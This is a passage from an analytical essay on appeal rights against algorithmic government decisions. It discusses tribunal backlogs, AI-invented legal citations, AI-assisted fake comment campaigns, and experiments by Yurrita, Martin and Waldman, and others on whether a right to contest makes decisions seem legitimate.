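*Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that British tribunals received 46,000 new social security appeals from April to June 2026, 55 per cent more than a year earlier. It does not attribute the increase to AI, and another plausible cause is the clearing of a backlog. Most of these appeals concern Personal Independence Payment, and claimants can appeal only after the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has finished its reconsideration. In the three months to April, DWP completed 42 per cent more reconsiderations than a year before, while new requests rose by only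 10 per cent. Clearing the backlog probably sent many people on to the tribunal at once.

The tribunal cannot keep up with the rise in appeals, whatever its cause. It closed 31,000 cases in the quarter and ended with about 129,000 still open. At that rate, it would need roughly a year to clear them even if nobody filed another. Claimants won 60 per cent of hearings, the same as a year earlier. This is weak evidence about the quality of the extra appeals, because the average case was 37 weeks old when the tribunal closed it and so dated from before most of the rise.

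There is better evidence that AI produces some bad claims. In August 2025 Australia's Fair Work Commission, which hears workplace disputes, dismissed an application that a man had prepared with ChatGPT and filed more than two years late. It said the application had no merit and had wasted everyone's time. The Commission's president has since named AI tools as a likely cause of a steep increase in claims. By late 2025 a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court cases worldwide involving material that AI had invented, such as citations of nonexistent rulings. Both lawyers and people without lawyers had filed many of these.

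For general policies, the greater danger is false evidence of public opinion. In June 2025 the air quality authority for the Los Angeles area voted seven to five to reject proposed limits on gas heaters. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the limits through an AI-assisted campaign platform, the Los Angeles Times later reported. When staff contacted a few of the supposed senders, some said they knew nothing about the comments.

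A forum can protect itself by judging arguments rather than counting letters, since 20,000 copies of an objection are no stronger than one. British employment tribunals already group claims against the same employer under a lead case. From April to June 2026, they received 11,000 such claims in 500 groups, about 22 per group. A flood tribunal could use AI to group submissions in the same way and hear each distinct argument once. But a system that sorts by similarity could easily file the one letter about a blocked culvert with thousands of general complaints about flooding. A person should therefore read a random sample from every group, and any resident should be able to ask for their letter to be read separately.

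## Whether a right to challenge makes people accept decisions

If a tribunal hears every argument about the flood plan and then upholds it, the inland town still loses 80 million. Supporters of contestability often expect the residents to accept the loss more readily because they were heard. This claim concerns perceived legitimacy, not whether the government is entitled to impose the plan, and researchers can test it with experiments.

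The claim that a right to challenge makes people accept decisions draws on research into procedural justice, which examines what makes people consider a procedure fair. The psychologist Tom Tyler argued, from studies of police and courts, that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily if they had a chance to speak and the authorities treated them neutrally and with respect. *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) reports that Tyler found even people left worse off by a decision were willing to comply if the process was fair.

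An appeal seems a natural way to give people that chance. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) summarises earlier findings that people think a procedure is fairer when they have a legitimate way to contest the result, and less fair when the original decision-maker also hears the appeal. In an experiment by Lee and co-authors, an algorithm allocated shares among a group, whose members thought the result was fairer when they could correct or appeal it. A budget also allocates shares among a group, though the town and the coast are not really cooperating.

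### Early experiments on appeals against algorithms

The first large test went against the theory. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports an online experiment on social media platforms' content moderation decisions. It compared several forms of appeal with no appeal, and measured how fair, accountable and trustworthy people found the decisions and how much control they felt. None of the appeals improved any of these measures. People used their appeals to dispute the decision, but also to object to automation, to the platform's inconsistency and to the aim of moderating content. An appeal about one post could not settle these broader objections.

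In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) found a clear benefit from a right to challenge. Their 267 participants read about Kim, a fictional applicant whose bank had refused a loan for a house or a holiday. The researchers randomly varied whether the bank explained the refusal, whether an employee checked cases in which the system had low confidence, and whether Kim could contest the result.

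Participants rated the procedure as fairer when Kim could contest the refusal. The right to contest accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in their ratings, setting aside variation due to the other factors. The employee's checks made no detectable difference. Explanations accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation in a separate rating of how fairly the bank had informed Kim. The two percentages concern different ratings, so they don't show that explanations work better than appeals. Ratings of the procedure predicted how fair people found the process overall better than ratings of the information did.

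Part of the benefit follows almost by definition. The right to appeal had by far its largest effect on the question of whether Kim could get the decision corrected, one of seven questions about the procedure. The results for two of the other questions are less encouraging.

| Average rating, from −3 to 3 | No appeal | New information, same reviewer | New human reviewer, same information |
|---|---|---|---|
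| Kim had a voice | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Kim could influence the outcome | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

Even with an appeal, people on average disagreed that Kim had a voice or any influence. Vaccaro and colleagues' participants gained no sense of control either, so the two results conflict less than they first seem to.

The two kinds of appeal did about equally well overall. This doesn't necessarily contradict the older finding that people prefer a new reviewer, because Kim could submit new information only to the old reviewer. For the flood plan, a tribunal could offer both a new reviewer and the chance to submit new information.

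### An appeal compared with a better result

Martin and Waldman asked about legitimacy directly in nine surveys, each with roughly 400 to 540 Americans. Respondents read short descriptions of decisions that companies had made by algorithm, such as whom to hire or which insurance claims to pay. They then moved a slider to show how far they agreed that each decision was legitimate, on a hidden scale from −100 to 100.

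In one of these surveys, 500 people read descriptions that varied both the result and the safeguard. The table shows how each change affected the average rating. Each safeguard is compared with a company that only told people a computer had made the decision.

| Change in the description | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|
| A bad result for the person instead of a good one | −27.4 |
| An appeal to a review board | +8.3 |
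| A yearly audit by an outside firm | +3.0 |
| A professional to oversee the system | −0.4, which could be chance |
| An assessment of the system's impact | −4.6 |

The appeal did better than any other safeguard, but whether the result was good or bad mattered more than three times as much. Martin and Waldman also give a comparison more favorable to appeals, in which the average rating of bad results rose from −4 with no safeguard mentioned to 18 with an appeal. Those figures come from different surveys, so different respondents, or the mention of any safeguard, may explain some of the rise. Good results scored 33 without an appeal and 36 with one.

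An appeal did little to make up for bad grounds. In another survey, some of the decisions depended partly on a person's race, which lowered the rating by about 40 points. The benefit of an appeal then shrank to less than 2 points, which could be due to chance. The town's residents might react similarly if they learned that the minister had moved the money to win a coastal seat. But respondents knew about the use of race only because the researchers told them. When nobody can follow a method, bad grounds may stay hidden, and an appeal could then reassure people who would be angry if they knew.

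### What a human reviewer adds

People often ask for human involvement but give it little credit. In the loan experiment, 75 of the 267 participants wanted more human involvement, but the participants who read that an employee checked uncertain cases thought the process was slightly less consistent and more prone to bias.

Experiments on government decisions have also produced conflicting results. Researchers in Finland surveyed 842 senior officials and 3,245 citizens about algorithms in child protection and found that both human discretion and transparency raised perceived legitimacy. In research on China's Covid health codes, however, people who were sure they posed no risk were less likely to call a quarantine decision reasonable if officials had taken part than if a computer model had decided alone.

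One possible explanation is that people judge the particular human. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) found that a decision-maker's profile affects how fair the process seems because it changes whether people see that person as able and honest. In that case, to win the town's acceptance, the flood tribunal would need human members who know something about floods and have no stake in the coast.

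### Giving reasons without showing the whole process

Karl and Jenny de Fine Licht argued in 2020 that a government can win acceptance for AI decisions by justifying them, without making the whole process public. The process, as they describe it, covers the debates in which officials set the system's goals, the work of building it, and the code and records of its use. They cite a comedy sketch in which an official types in a woman's details and announces "Computer says no." Showing her the algorithm would only make the scene more absurd, because she wants a reason.

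They think full transparency could even reduce acceptance. People would have too much material to absorb, and might suspect that the real code was hidden elsewhere. Officials who deliberate in front of an audience find it harder to change their minds or ask basic questions. Real decision-making is also messy, so people who see it may be disappointed. A short justification avoids these problems, and people can still learn from it what the government decided, why, who is responsible and where to appeal. Auditors and researchers could still examine the rest.

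The de Fine Lichts argue that having to give reasons disciplines officials before they decide, in reply to the objection that officials could invent respectable reasons afterwards. They cite research on lobbyists in the European Union, who present serious arguments even in private, but admit that their analysis rests on many assumptions and guesses. The Finnish result on transparency gives their analysis some support. The loan experiment supports it less, because an explanation improved people's view of the information but hardly changed their view of the procedure.

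For the flood plan, the minister might publish a page explaining that the sea wall saves more lives even after discounting future lives at 2 per cent. That could satisfy most people, and it would meet part of Lazar's demand for publicity. But the page would be just as persuasive if the forecast of 30 lives were wrong. The argument is about what people will accept, so it gives no reason to think a justification could replace independent re-verification.

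### From one applicant's loan to a public policy

If Kim appeals the loan decision, no other applicant loses. With the flood plan, a right to appeal reassures the town but may worry people on the coast, who could lose their sea wall through an appeal. Martin and Waldman found that an appeal barely affected how people rated good results, but those people couldn't lose their results through somebody else's appeal. An experiment on the flood plan would have to ask people in both places.

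Research on public policy confirms that whether people accept a decision depends heavily on its outcome. *Matter of Life or Death* reports an experiment in which 1,243 people in Finland judged a parliamentary decision on euthanasia. Whether the decision went the way they wanted mattered most, although involving experts and citizens also helped. *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* reports two survey experiments in which people likewise found a decision much more acceptable when it went their way. A government cannot give opposing sides the outcome each wants, so it has a reason to care about procedure even if its effect is smaller.

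Most experiments on AI in government vary who decides or how well the system works, and few vary only the right to appeal. In one that compared EU decisions by politicians, by AI alone and by the two together, the 572 participants considered the existing arrangements the most democratic. In two German studies with more than 3,000 participants, people choosing between algorithms for policing and health care would give up transparency and the involvement of affected groups for small gains in effectiveness. So people may not insist on safeguards that a government owes them.

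In an experiment on AI in tax, welfare and law enforcement, participants who read about gains in efficiency trusted the institutions more but felt that citizens had less control. Trust and perceived control both fell sharply when participants were reminded of the risks. Being unable to challenge decisions was only one of those risks, so the experiment doesn't show how much trust or perceived control a right of appeal would restore.

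Swedish work on school closures comes closer to the flood plan, because a closure also takes something from a whole community. In *Det är inte över förrän det är över* (roughly, "It isn't over until it's over"), de Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson (2023) theorize that announcing a decision prompts the people affected to reconsider what they think of it, so it may matter how politicians explain the decision afterwards and whether people can still have a say. Having a say at that stage is weaker than contestability, because the politicians may listen with no intention of changing anything.

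### Answers to a survey and behaviour in a real dispute

Most of these participants judged a stranger's case in a few minutes. Martin and Waldman's respondents rated 20 to 30 descriptions in about ten minutes. The town's residents would have years to think about the plan, and would know whether anyone had answered their letters.

Research on government services is also biased towards single cases. Horvath, James and colleagues (2025), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, asked people in Britain about permits, including immigration visas. Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Automation and Discretion*, had 43 people use a self-service kiosk while researchers secretly played the part of the AI. This made the experience more realistic, but they still tested individual transactions, such as renewing an identity document.

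People who have been through a real appeal can be much less impressed. *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice* (Are) describes serious gaps in Instagram's and TikTok's appeals, based on a study of activists, sex workers, sex educators and others who had tried to recover removed posts or accounts. These users are not a random sample, and many had good reason to be angry. But they had learned how the appeals worked by using them, which someone who only reads about a "review board" cannot do.

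The experiments also measured different things. Yurrita and colleagues measured perceived fairness. Martin and Waldman measured whether people agreed that a decision was legitimate, but the decisions came from companies, which people can often refuse to deal with. Neither observed whether anyone complied with a decision they disliked, which is what a government would most want to know.

### Acceptance without correction

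Martin and Waldman's respondents learned that people could appeal to a review board, but not how often the board corrected mistakes. A board that rejected every appeal would fit the same description and produce the same 8-point gain. A government could therefore gain acceptance from an appeal process that never changes a decision.

Such a process would raise perceived legitimacy without making decisions more legitimate. Abiri writes that people accept decisions when they can question them and get a prompt, impartial reconsideration with a remedy. The experiments suggest that people may settle for less, at least on paper, so their acceptance is poor evidence that they got these things. For example, a Robodebt victim whose debt the tribunal cancelled might reasonably have thought the system worked.

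Reassurance can do harm even when the forum is good. In the earlier example of deterrence, there was no advantage in giving unsupported conclusions once the chance of exposure was above 10 per cent. If people challenge a quarter of decisions and half of the challenges to unsupported conclusions succeed, the chance is 12.5 per cent. Suppose people then challenge only 15 per cent of decisions because the forum has a good reputation. The chance of exposure falls to 7.5 per cent, which makes unsupported conclusions advantageous again.

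A forum that publishes every fault it finds may instead make people trust the government less, much as the de Fine Lichts fear full transparency would. The four mistakes in NICE's dementia model were embarrassing, but patients were better off because someone found them. If a government judged its flood tribunal by opinion polls, it would have a reason to prefer one that found no faults.

Researchers could test how much people's acceptance of a decision depends on how often the tribunal corrects faults. They could give two groups the same description of the flood plan and the tribunal, then tell one group that the tribunal had corrected nine of the last ten faults that auditors later confirmed, and the other that it had corrected one. If both groups accepted the plan equally readily, their acceptance would not indicate whether the tribunal was effective.
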